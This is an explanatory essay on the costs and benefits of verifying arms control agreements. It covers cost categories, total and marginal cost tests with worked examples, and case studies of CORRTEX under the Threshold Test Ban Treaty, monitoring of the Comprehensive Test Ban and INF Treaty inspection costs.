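# When verifying an arms control agreement costs more than the agreement is worth

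## What verification costs and how it is weighed against an agreement

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to limit, reduce or give up particular weapons or military activities. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several on their nuclear forces between 1972 and 1991, and larger groups of states have signed treaties on tanks and aircraft in Europe, on chemical weapons and on biological weapons. More recently, researchers have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence. These would cover the specialised chips that run it or the largest computations that produce it, or would commit the United States and China to pause its development.

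Each party gains from such a promise only as far as the others keep it, and rivals who need a treaty seldom trust one another enough to take that for granted, so they check. Checking takes money and staff, lets foreigners see things that a state or a company would rather hide, and sometimes fails. These burdens can turn an agreement that every party would otherwise sign into a bad bargain. For much of the Cold War, few people asked about them. Krass (1996) recalled in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* that the question would have seemed odd while each superpower was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on its forces.

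### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. Verification means judging from that information whether the party complies, and the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgment at the political level. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides the process further. Treaty language defines what the parties may do, monitoring systems gather data, analysts interpret the data, political leaders decide whether the analysis shows a violation, and the parties then try to resolve the dispute. More monitoring can settle ambiguities, but it can also create them if the additional data are unreliable or inconsistent.

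States monitor each other from outside and from inside. National technical means are the satellites, radars, seismometers and other sensors that a state uses without the other side's help. Krass traced the phrase to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 in an earlier book, *Verification* (1985), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a declared or suspected place. Portal monitoring stations inspectors permanently at the gates of a factory. The costs of verification are hard to add up because a state would run its satellites even without a treaty, whereas inspections exist only because a treaty provides for them.

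According to the Congressional Research Service, a verification system should detect violations, deter them by making cheating riskier and more expensive, and build confidence that the agreement is working. All three purposes serve the agreement. As Milburn and Watman (1979) wrote in *SALT II: Verification*, a paper on the second US-Soviet treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, "Verification has no intrinsic value outside the value of SALT itself." One therefore has to say what an agreement is worth before calling its verification system cheap or too expensive.

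### Four kinds of cost

Money is the easiest cost to see, but even it is hard to count. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) forecast that compliance and on-site inspection under five accords then under negotiation or awaiting ratification would cost the United States $0.6 billion to $3.0 billion in one-time costs and $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion a year. These figures were full economic costs, or what the government might pay a private firm to do all the work. The budget might rise by less, since an air force pilot could log training hours by flying inspectors. Krass found that on-site inspection had consistently cost less than predicted, but also that the official figures missed some costs, such as counterintelligence work by the FBI and the pay of soldiers whom the inspection agency treated as free. Hosting an inspection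 generally costs more than conducting one, because the host assumes most of the inspectors are trained intelligence officers and has to prepare the base so that they see what the treaty entitles them to see and little else.

That preparation points to the second cost, exposed secrets. Access for verification can reveal a country's weaknesses to an adversary, a harm called the security cost of transparency. Each side also learns from its own inspections, so it is hard to establish whether a given exchange leaves a country better or worse off. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served the US Congress, looked for a net assessment of the sensitive information gained and lost through inspections but could not get one, and Krass doubted that any existed. States can sometimes protect secrets by spending more money. For chemical inspections, engineers worked on a portable instrument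 designed to detect banned agents but not most legitimate ones, and this restriction added substantially to its price.

Where a treaty reaches civilian factories, private industry bears a third cost. Firms prepare for visits, train staff, fill in declarations and risk losing trade secrets. This is politically difficult because a few firms pay while the whole country benefits. Estimates of such burdens also vary widely. Export controls restrict trade rather than verify agreements, but estimates of their cost show the problem. Krass compared one economist's estimate of at least $20 billion a year in lost American exports with a figure of about $0.85 billion that he derived from Office of Technology Assessment data. The studies covered different sets of controls, which explains part of the gap, but a twentyfold difference is reason to be suspicious of any single figure for an industry's losses.

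The fourth cost is false confidence, which never appears in a budget and goes unnoticed until late. Every agreement leaves some risk that a party cheats without detection. A government can allow for that risk if it knows how large it is, but not if it believes its monitoring is better than it is. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued that wrongly believing a threat has shrunk discourages a country from developing the tools that might actually shrink it, and that weak detection may tempt others to cheat. Krass saw the same danger in the chemical weapons treaty, whose existence might lead states to cut back intelligence work and neglect their defences.

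Giving inspectors wider access lowers the chance of false confidence but raises the risk of exposing secrets. Tightly limiting what they may see has the opposite effects.

Lists of verification costs often include a fifth item that does not belong there, the expense of giving up the banned activity. That expense may be large, but it is a cost of restraint. Krass reported preliminary estimates of $60–80 million a year for the worldwide monitoring of a comprehensive nuclear test ban, of which the United States would probably pay a quarter. The American programme to keep nuclear warheads safe and reliable without testing them was expected to cost $3.6–4.0 billion a year. Krass added that much of this maintenance would continue even if testing did, so nobody could say exactly how much of its cost to attribute to the ban. Whatever the right share, the quality of the seismometers would not change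 it. It belongs in the estimate of what the agreement is worth before verification costs are counted.

### Three comparisons

People who say that verification "costs too much" may have any of three comparisons in mind, and the answers can differ.

Under the total test, which is the broadest, an agreement passes if the gain from it exceeds all the costs and remaining risks. The gain, G, is how much better off a party is under mutual compliance than with no agreement, counting what it gives up through restraint but not the cost of verification. If C is the cost of verification, p is the chance of successful cheating and L is the loss that such cheating would inflict, the agreement passes when G − C − pL is greater than zero.

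The marginal test is narrower and covers only whether one added measure, such as a new set of inspections, reduces risk by more than it costs. If the measure costs c and lowers the chance of a loss L from p to q, it passes when (p − q)L is greater than c.

Suppose a party gains 100 from an agreement, in whatever unit the party uses to compare outcomes. Remote monitoring costs 5 and leaves a 10% chance of losing 200. Inspections would cost another 15 and cut that chance to 5%.

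| | Verification cost | Chance of loss | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring only | 5 | 10% | 20 | 75 |
| Remote monitoring and inspections | 20 | 5% | 10 | 70 |

The agreement passes the total test with or without inspections, since it is worth 70 with them and 75 without them, compared with zero for no agreement. The inspections fail the marginal test because they cost 15 and remove only 10 of expected loss, so the sensible course is to sign the agreement without them. It is a mistake to cite the inspections as proof that the agreement is a bad deal, or to defend them on the ground that the agreement is valuable.

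Small changes in the numbers would make the inspections worth their cost. The possible loss would have to be above 300, or the inspections would have to cut the chance of it to below 2.5%. Inspections can also pass the marginal test when the agreement is still not worth signing. If remote monitoring left a 60% chance of the original loss, the agreement would net −25. Inspections that cost 15 and lowered the chance to 45% would reduce the expected loss by 30, but the agreement would still net −10, so the party should refuse it. If the same inspections lowered the chance to 10%, the agreement would net 60 and be worth signing, but only with the inspections.

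False confidence can lead a government to sign an agreement that leaves it worse off. With remote monitoring alone, the agreement in the table is worthwhile until the chance of loss reaches 47.5%. A government that believes the chance is 10% when it is really 50% signs an agreement it thinks is worth 75 but is actually worth −5. The error may also make the loss larger, because a government that feels safe prepares less.

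Real inspections are harder to value than this. The chance of cheating depends partly on what the other side chooses, so inspections may deter a violation that never shows up in any record. Inspectors also use satellite images to decide where to look, and Krass saw inspections and satellites as complements, not substitutes, so the value of adding inspections depends on what is already in place. Some of that value may have little to do with catching anyone. Krass argued that the greatest benefit of inspections under the 1987 treaty that eliminated US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles was the political message that Moscow wished to cooperate. That is a legitimate reason to pay for inspections that would fail the marginal test on risk alone, but a government that relies on it should say how much the message is worth. Krass judged the treaty clearly worth its costs, with the possible exception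 of its portal monitoring, so in effect he applied both tests and got different answers.

The remaining comparison sets the cost of verification against what the banned activity would have cost. It is popular because both sides are in dollars. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that cuts in forces and purchases under the five accords would eventually save at least $9 billion a year, against recurring costs of no more than about $0.7 billion. By this measure, the accords looked cheap, even if the first year or two might bring a net expense. The comparison is a reasonable rough proxy for the total test when the weapons are expensive, the treaty causes the cuts, and the parties would be no less safe without the weapons.

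Those conditions often fail. Podvig and Woolf (2019) write in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that many US-Soviet treaties simply ratified decisions about forces that the parties would probably have made anyway. Savings that would have come without a treaty are not a return on verifying it. Savings also don't measure the danger a weapon poses. A state can make simple biological weapons with equipment common in food processing, so giving them up may save it little money, while Krass expected worldwide monitoring of such a ban to be extremely expensive. The reason to pay for inspection, if there is one, is to prevent the deaths these weapons could cause. A nuclear test ban can lose money even before monitoring costs are counted. By Krass's figures, a single laser laboratory, which the US government justified almost entirely as compensation for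 the lack of tests, would cost more than the country would save by forgoing about five tests a year. Krass accepted that the ban was no bargain in purely economic terms, but still thought that an end to nuclear explosions would be well worth several times the cost of monitoring the ban.

### From adequate verification to cost-effectiveness

For two decades, official American standards defined how good monitoring had to be but did not address how much to spend on it. In the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to change the other side's security before that side can respond. Under Milburn and Watman's more exact definition, verification is adequate when it makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant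 violation. They did not think verification had to detect every minute breach, since its purpose was to protect the substance of the treaty, not to win legal arguments. Specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied unattainable certainty. They graded adequacy by level of confidence, from high to very low (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

The Reagan administration thought this standard too lax. It held that the Soviet Union had broken treaties in ways that created no military risk, that tolerating such breaches was politically harmful, and that the United States should be able to detect them too. It therefore adopted a new standard, "effective" verification. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, welcomed the new standard as more stringent and more reliant on on-site inspection. He attacked the assumptions behind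 the older one, including that the mere possibility of detection deters violations and that secret violations bring no useful advantage.

A dispute over a Soviet radar shows how the standards differed. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. Dewey listed the radar among the militarily significant violations. Podvig and Woolf call its significance questionable because the Soviet Union had built it for early warning, it was unsuited to directing interceptors, and it required no American countermeasure. Their argument is stronger, since the CIA itself doubted at the time that the radar was part of a missile defence. The radar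 still violated the treaty, as the Soviet Union eventually admitted. The violation raised fair doubts about Soviet conduct under other treaties, and the "effective" standard was meant to cover such cases.

In practice, though, the two standards were quite similar, according to the Congressional Research Service. It cites Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator for Reagan, who told the Senate in 1988 that the intermediate-range missile treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force unnoticed. Both standards also left open whether the United States would act on what it found. Many critics in those years opposed treaties for that reason, and no amount of monitoring would have answered their objection.

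Cost entered the debate with inspections, which were visible and had budget lines. By 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment was advising Congress that it would have to weigh the benefits and risks of increasingly comprehensive verification and decide how much of the nation's resources to give it. Then the Soviet threat receded and several treaties took effect at once. In August 1995 the inspector general of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the government body responsible for these treaties, warned that the United States would be unable to meet the funding obligations of all the agreements under consideration. Having made international commitments was no longer a sufficient reason to pay. In a report quoted by Krass, the inspector general demanded that every agreement be subject to a "rigorous cost-benefit analysis of the contribution each makes to vital U ...".

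Krass accepted the principle but complained that Congress applied it selectively. Many members were ready to abandon the ABM Treaty, which cost little to verify, for a missile defence that would cost tens of billions of dollars. His complaint about inconsistency was fair, but a lax standard for weapons does not justify applying one to treaties.

Analysts did address the narrower, marginal question. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000), a Sandia National Laboratories study, compared the cost and effectiveness of several ways to watch missile silos. Cost also influenced negotiations. The United States and Russia made verification under the 2010 New START treaty simpler and cheaper than under its 1991 predecessor, partly because each side had already learned a good deal about the other's forces from fifteen years of inspections. U.S. law still uses the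 older vocabulary. The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on the degree to which the United States can verify an agreement.

### The American total in 1996

Krass calculated that arms control cost the United States $945 million to $1,045 million a year in the mid-1990s. That was about 0.4% of the $260 billion military budget, and he noted that the total would have to nearly triple to reach 1%.

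The figure covers much more than verification. About $400 million was aid to help former Soviet republics dismantle weapons, and another $220 million was research and development. That leaves roughly $300–400 million for everything else, including inspections, the destruction of some equipment and the administration of export controls. The total excludes the destruction of American chemical weapons, which he tentatively put at $10 billion, and the sales that industry lost to export controls. Most importantly, it excludes spending on satellites and other intelligence.

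During the Cold War, analysts treated satellites as a "free good" for arms control, since the military needed them anyway. The intelligence agencies have always refused to estimate what share of their work serves treaties. Krass guessed that arms control took at most a tenth of the budgets of the three main agencies that ran satellites and processed their data, or about $1 billion a year. Including that amount would double his total but still leave it under 1% of the military budget. Adding $1 billion for industry's lost sales, the low end of his range, would bring the total above 1%, though those losses come from restricting trade and would never appear in a government budget.

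The total test needs the spending that would disappear if there were no treaty, which a tenth share of the bill does not measure. Elsewhere in its study, the Congressional Budget Office did count costs this way. It left out the cost of retiring old submarines, which the navy would have done anyway, but included the cost of cutting out their missile sections, which only a treaty required. By the same rule, a satellite that the United States would have launched anyway adds nothing to the cost of arms control, while one bought to watch a treaty adds its full price, which was then perhaps $0.75 billion to $1.5 billion. The Budget Office thought it unlikely that many such satellites would be bought, and added that treaties might reduce the need for satellites by calming tensions and leaving fewer sites to watch. Six years later, Krass found that the number of satellites was falling.

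The "free good" assumption was therefore closer to the truth, up to a point, than a one-tenth share would suggest. But a satellite that is photographing a missile base for treaty purposes can't photograph something else at the same time. Dewey maintained that the Krasnoyarsk radar went unnoticed for about eighteen months because American intelligence was concentrating its limited resources on a few important routes across the Soviet Union. Using satellites for verification means giving up whatever they would otherwise have seen, and no published figure measures that loss.

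Krass concluded that judgments about whether arms control was worth its cost would always be political and subjective, and that better accounting would not settle them. Some costs could be estimated to within 10 or 20%, others only to the nearest power of ten, and he considered the benefits and risks both unquantifiable and impossible to put on a common scale. Yet he weighed benefits against costs himself when he called arms control as a whole "an excellent bargain".

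Governments are in the same position. By signing or refusing, a state implicitly judges whether the gain exceeds the costs and risks. Leaving out the numbers only makes that judgment harder to check. The numbers need not be exact. In the example above, a government that cannot say whether the chance of loss is 5% or 30% should still sign, because signing is the better choice at any chance below 47.5%. If its advisers disagree about whether the chance is 40% or 60%, the disagreement affects whether it should sign.

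The gain is usually the hardest number to agree on. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that people have for the same treaty. Some want to dismantle arsenals and the interests behind them, some want to limit the weapons that reward striking first, and some want to hold back a dangerous rival while keeping their own side ahead. Two officials with different aims can agree on every figure for cost and risk and still disagree about whether to sign. They have less reason to disagree about an added inspection, because the gain of 100 appears in both rows of the table and cancels out when we subtract one row from the other. The marginal test therefore depends only on the price of the measure, the size of the possible loss and the change in the likelihood of that loss.

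## Measuring nuclear test yields under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The marginal test is easiest to apply when a government adds one expensive measure to a treaty that already works. The United States did this with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT), roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries signed the treaty in 1974, and until it entered into force in 1990, the United States estimated Soviet yields with seismometers far from the test sites. The treaty that entered into force included a right to measure large explosions at the test site, by a method called CORRTEX. Krass calls this addition "a textbook example of verification overkill".

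### Sixteen years without ratification

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty at a Moscow summit, where they could not agree on long-range missiles and wanted some other success to announce. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100, and the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Distant seismometers could have monitored any of these limits. The 150-kiloton limit probably prevailed because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. The limit was not to take effect until April 1976, which gave the two countries time to negotiate a companion treaty on explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Until then, both could test larger warheads. The United States did, and its weapons scientists assumed that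 the Soviet Union had too.

The Senate did not consent to ratification until September 1990. In the meantime, both governments said they were keeping to the limit, while the United States conducted about 220 tests and the Soviet Union about 278. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted to ban all tests, and supporters of a complete ban feared that opponents would use the ratification vote to attach conditions that blocked such a ban. Presidents Reagan and Bush opposed a complete ban. They wanted a better way to verify the threshold treaty before it was ratified, and they wanted it ratified before they would consider any further limits.

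### Estimating yield from a distance

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure the size of the first waves to arrive and average the readings from many stations to obtain a magnitude, M. They convert this to a yield in kilotons, q, with a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction

The constants A and B come from earlier explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for the rock beneath the test site. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves much more than the rock under the Soviet sites, so a Soviet bomb produces a stronger signal than an American bomb of the same yield. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

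In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that the centre's yield estimates for Soviet tests needed to be corrected downward. To avoid underestimating any test, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Legal tests near the treaty's 150-kiloton limit could then look like violations, and between 1981 and 1990 the US executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine attribute these accusations to the small correction. When yields are corrected using the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed the limit, but no more than random error would produce.

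Under the treaty, the parties were to exchange yields and other data on ratification for two tests in each geologically distinct testing area. These data would have helped to determine the correction. But American doubts about Soviet yields delayed ratification, and the exchange, which could have settled those doubts, did not take place until June 1988.

### How CORRTEX works

CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments) measures the shock wave in the rock right next to the bomb. The larger the explosion, the faster this wave expands at first. All "hydrodynamic" methods rely on this principle, and CORRTEX was the most recent and best of them, according to *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods*, a 1988 paper by the physicist Frederick Lamb.

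The testing country first announces the explosion and drills a deep hole for the bomb. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres away, take samples of the rock and lower a coaxial cable. Instruments at the surface send electrical signals down the cable to track its length. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, shortening the intact part over a few milliseconds. Analysts use the rate of shortening to work out how fast the wave is expanding. They then calculate the yield by fitting a formula, derived from earlier American tests, to a selected part of the record.

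The method uses instruments closer to the explosion than seismology does, but it too infers yield from the motion of rock. At a depth of about 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the crushing point changes the estimate for a test near the limit by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which part of the record analysts use. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, a 4.5-millisecond stretch gave estimates averaging 110 kilotons, while a 3.7-millisecond stretch gave an average of 60. Analysts knew to prefer the shorter stretch only from experience with that kind of rock and that size of bomb, and they would have less experience to draw on at a Soviet site.

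### What the extra accuracy was worth

Supporters of CORRTEX argued that distant seismometers could not measure yields accurately enough for effective verification, according to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*. They claimed that CORRTEX had an uncertainty of 30% for tests above 50 kilotons, compared with 50% for distant seismometers. Krass calculates from these figures that, for a test at the legal limit, CORRTEX would have a 90% chance of giving a result between 115 and 195 kilotons. The range for seismometers would be 100 to 225 kilotons.

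The uncertainty in seismic yield estimates troubled American analysts, but it was also a risk for any Soviet planner who wanted to cheat, because the planner could not know in advance which way the error would go. Officials often described it instead as a margin within which the Soviet Union could cheat safely. In 1987 a Pentagon official told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. He was using an older and wider estimate of the error, a factor of two in either direction. Even on that estimate, as van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or less, and the same chance of registering at 600 or more.

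A rough calculation shows how much CORRTEX would have added. It uses the two ranges that Krass gives and assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as van der Vink and Paine describe. It also assumes that the United States would allege a violation only if a result fell above the range for a legal test, which means above 225 kilotons for seismometers or 195 for CORRTEX. The chance that a single test would prompt an allegation would then be as follows.

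| True yield (kilotons) | Distant seismometers | CORRTEX |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (legal) | 5% | 5% |
| 200 | 32% | 56% |
| 225 | 50% | 82% |
| 300 | 88% | over 99% |

Krass writes that the improved accuracy would not have significantly reduced the Soviet ability to cheat. On these figures that is too strong, because CORRTEX would have made a single modest violation considerably easier to catch. His conclusion is easier to defend as a claim that such a violation was worth little. The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned that an occasional undetected violation would bring little military advantage, and that a sustained series of tests above the limit would be noticed. If the errors were independent, there would be only one chance in eight that seismic monitoring would catch none of three tests at 225 kilotons. High-yield tests also became less valuable over time, as missiles grew more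 accurate and weapons designers got better at predicting the yield of a large bomb from a smaller test.

The same Pentagon official argued that violations could still matter because most Soviet long-range missile warheads had yields of around 500 kilotons, which would make tests of 300 to 450 kilotons militarily significant. But distant seismometers were most likely to catch tests of that size. In the table, CORRTEX improves detection most at 225 kilotons and much less at 300.

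### What CORRTEX cost

The Congressional Budget Office expected the threshold treaty and its companion treaty to cost the United States $85 million to $200 million in one-time expenses, plus $50 million to $100 million a year. Research and development made up $50 million to $150 million of the one-time cost, and the government had already spent much of that by 1990. For the annual estimate, the office assumed that the United States would monitor two to six Soviet tests a year, which works out to roughly $17 million to $25 million per test, including the cost of receiving Soviet teams in Nevada.

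Measuring a yield on site required experienced weapons scientists, drilling equipment and perhaps ten weeks at the site before each explosion. With five or six large tests a year, Americans would have been at the Soviet site almost continuously. If a country planned fewer than two large tests in a year, the treaty still let the other side choose two of that country's tests to measure, a minimum that fell to one after five years.

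In January 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Nuclear Treaties Have Downside* reported a lower estimate from the US On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out the inspections. The agency expected the new measures to cost $100 million more over three years than remote monitoring. Early forecasts for other treaties were too high, but Krass would discount the Budget Office's estimate for this treaty only slightly, given the staff and equipment involved. Neither figure accounts for the exposure of secrets in Nevada. American military and nuclear weapons agencies worried about Soviet inspectors spending long periods near the holes that held American bombs, and effective counterintelligence would have added to the cost.

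To apply the marginal test, suppose the Soviet Union was certain to attempt one 200-kiloton test every year. CORRTEX would raise the chance of an allegation by about 24 percentage points. Even if every allegation undid all the harm from the test, that harm would have to exceed $200 million per test to justify spending $50 million a year. If the chance of an attempt was only one in ten, the harm would have to exceed $2 billion. At the inspection agency's lower cost, these thresholds fall by about a third. Nobody produced a plausible account of how 50 extra kilotons in an isolated test could do the United States that much damage, and nobody at the ratification hearings asked what the measure would cost.

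### A cheaper way to get the same accuracy

This calculation favors CORRTEX because it compares the method with seismology as it stood before the Soviet Union opened its test sites. The conditions that made CORRTEX accurate, such as advance notice and detailed knowledge of the rock, would have improved seismic estimates too. Seismologists could also combine estimates from different kinds of waves. Combining three methods with independent errors of a factor of two reduces the error to a factor of 1.5. Stations inside the Soviet Union would have made this easier because some useful waves fade with distance.

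The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. Van der Vink and Paine rely on this finding, but it is not independent support because van der Vink directed the study. Both men also worked for organisations involved in placing seismometers in the Soviet Union. Reagan administration witnesses called the study flawed but did not provide technical evidence when a congressional committee asked for it.

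Limited later evidence supported the study. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Van der Vink and Paine could compare four of these with readings from a seismic station in Norway, and the seismic estimates for all four fell within the 30% error that supporters claimed for CORRTEX.

In 1988 the two governments also tried both methods on one explosion in each country. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion from seismic waves, very close to the on-site result. The *Washington Post* reported CORRTEX readings of 155 to 163 kilotons for the American explosion, which seemed to put the United States over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that Soviet seismometers had shown 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. Neither result proves much, since a single explosion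 cannot establish a method's average error, and the American readings were consistent with a legal test. But the joint experiment did provide explosions of known yield for calibrating seismometers. The Budget Office thought that a few years of CORRTEX measurements might make distant seismometers as accurate as CORRTEX, after which the United States might continue using it only for its symbolic value.

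The Soviet Union was willing to accept seismic stations on its territory. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The following year, members of Congress proposed a government network of 12 stations, and Moscow strongly signaled that it would agree. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. If such a network had been installed and calibrated, CORRTEX would have reduced the risk of undetected cheating very little, so it fails the marginal test even more clearly.

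### Verification as the price of ratification

The best defence of CORRTEX is that it secured the Senate's consent. The Senate had twice failed to complete ratification, and several senators had said they lacked confidence in estimates of Soviet yields. Robert Einhorn of the State Department, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said that treaties needing legislative approval must meet "higher standards in terms of verifiability and equality" than American security would require without a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly argued that technical analysis alone cannot settle how much verification a treaty needs, because the answer depends partly on what people think of the treaty's benefits and the other side's motives. A senator who deeply distrusted Moscow could in good faith want more verification than a seismologist thought necessary.

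If the treaty would have failed without CORRTEX, the cost of CORRTEX should be compared with all the benefits of ratification. A verification measure that catches no cheating may still be worth funding if a valuable agreement depends on it. But the spending then serves to secure ratification, and a government should not also count the political consent as a reduction in risk.

Ratification achieved little. Both countries had observed the limit since 1976, and international law already obliged them not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed. Van der Vink and Paine credit the negotiations with improving attitudes towards Soviet compliance and setting precedents for intrusive inspection. Those were real gains, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had already brought American inspectors to Soviet bases. Ratification did not open the way to a complete ban either. The Bush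 administration told the Senate that it would need an undefined period of experience with the new measures before considering further limits.

It is also doubtful that winning the senators' consent required a method as expensive as CORRTEX. Some of the officials who demanded it wanted testing to continue. Frank Gaffney, who had been a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban saw the method's limitations as virtues, because time spent discussing it was time not spent on a complete ban. That delay served their aims but did nothing to help detect violations. Justifying CORRTEX as necessary for consent would require evidence that a cheaper measure could not have won the same votes, and the White House never tested whether the seismic network could. Part of the senators' distrust also came from the accusations of cheating, which rested on a correction that the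 government's own advisers had deliberately set too low.

The costs continued after the vote. A Pentagon official told the newspaper that the United States had managed without these inspection rights before, but now had to use them in full or seem unserious about verification.

### What the testing moratoria did to the bill

The expected costs never materialized because the Soviet Union stopped testing. It conducted its last test on 24 October 1990, less than two months before the treaty entered into force. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium in October 1991, and Boris Yeltsin kept to it. The United States continued testing until Congress imposed a moratorium in the autumn of 1992. The United States had insisted on a way to measure Soviet tests, but for almost two years the only explosions that the new rules could open to foreign measurement were in Nevada.

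By the mid-1990s the On-Site Inspection Agency was spending about $4 million a year, around 8% of its budget, to remain ready in case testing resumed. This was less than a tenth of the lowest annual cost the Budget Office had forecast, though the money already spent on research could not be recovered. The savings came from political decisions to stop testing, not from CORRTEX. The Budget Office could not reasonably have been expected to predict those decisions in detail, but there were signs by 1990 that testing might stop. The Soviet Union had already stopped testing for 19 months in the mid-1980s. After two tests leaked radioactive material in 1989, a protest movement in Kazakhstan demanded the closure of the main test site, and Moscow announced early in 1990 that it would phase out testing there.

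### Monitoring a ban on all tests

CORRTEX could not help verify the next treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996 and forbids all nuclear explosions. The method requires the testing country to announce the date and let inspectors drill a hole beside the bomb, which a country testing in secret would not do. Monitoring the ban means detecting small, unannounced explosions anywhere in the world. The system's designers therefore planned a global network of seismometers, underwater microphones, and detectors of very low-frequency sound and radioactive material in the air. The stations would send their data to one or more international centres for all parties to use, and the treaty would also allow some on-site inspections.

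Early estimates put the cost of setting up the international monitoring network at $100 million. The United States would pay a quarter of the $60 million to $80 million annual running cost, or $15 million to $20 million, much less than the $50 million to $100 million it had expected to spend measuring a few announced explosions under the threshold treaty and its companion. The United States also had its own monitoring network, which cost between $10 million and $100 million a year in the mid-1990s and could detect explosions of one kiloton or less. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) lists such national networks alongside the international one.

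One reason for the difference in price is that precise yields matter much less under a complete ban. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2017, published estimates of its yield ranged from 30 to 300 kilotons, and later research put it between 148 and 328. Analysts could have argued for years about whether the test complied with a 150-kiloton limit, but any of those yields would violate a complete ban. Verifying a complete ban is difficult because very small explosions must be told apart from earthquakes and mining blasts, and measuring large bombs more exactly doesn't help with that.

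Maintaining the American arsenal without tests cost far more than monitoring the ban. This cost of restraint was $3.6 billion to $4.0 billion a year, roughly 50 times the cost of running the entire international network. If the network were free, the United States would save only about half of 1% of what it spent on maintenance. The case for the ban therefore depends on how much it slows the development and spread of nuclear weapons. Krass noted, however, that many states without nuclear weapons regarded the American maintenance programme as testing by other means. If that view weakened their support for the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, the ban would be worth less.

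The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The US Senate voted against it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

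## Missile and troop inspections under the INF, CFE and START treaties

Most of the expected costs of measuring nuclear tests were never incurred because the testing stopped. Inspections did take place under the missile and troop treaties that the United States signed from 1987 onwards, and cost records exist for two of these treaties.

### Forecast and outcome under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It took effect in June 1988 and provided for thirteen years of inspections. In the first three years the United States spent $128 million destroying 403 Pershing ballistic missiles and 443 ground-launched cruise missiles. The Pershings accounted for 84% of that, partly because the army flew their rocket stages home from West Germany to destroy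 them. The Soviet Union eliminated its 1,846 missiles on time and without outside help.

Monitoring turned out cheaper than expected, as figures collected by Krass show.

| | 1990 forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of Soviet and allied bases, 1991–2001 | $10–20 million | $7.5 million |
| Portal monitoring at two factories, per year | $30–50 million | $12.4 million |
| All monitoring over thirteen years | $641–1,216 million | $490 million |

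The forecasts come from the Congressional Budget Office. The later figures for bases and factories come from *Arms Control* (1991), an audit by the General Accounting Office, which examines government spending for Congress. They work out at about $60,000 for each base inspection. The $490 million is an estimate made in 1992, when the inspections still had nine years to run, by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon.

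Part of the gap between forecast and outcome is due to accounting, because the Budget Office's full economic costs included military pay and the later figures omit most of it. Krass thought such hidden costs would typically add a few per cent, but his notes suggest more. A former director of the On-Site Inspection Agency put unbudgeted salaries at about $30 million a year, on top of a budget of somewhat under $100 million. If unbudgeted salaries added the same proportion to the cost of INF work, its real cost would have been around $640 million, the bottom of the forecast range.

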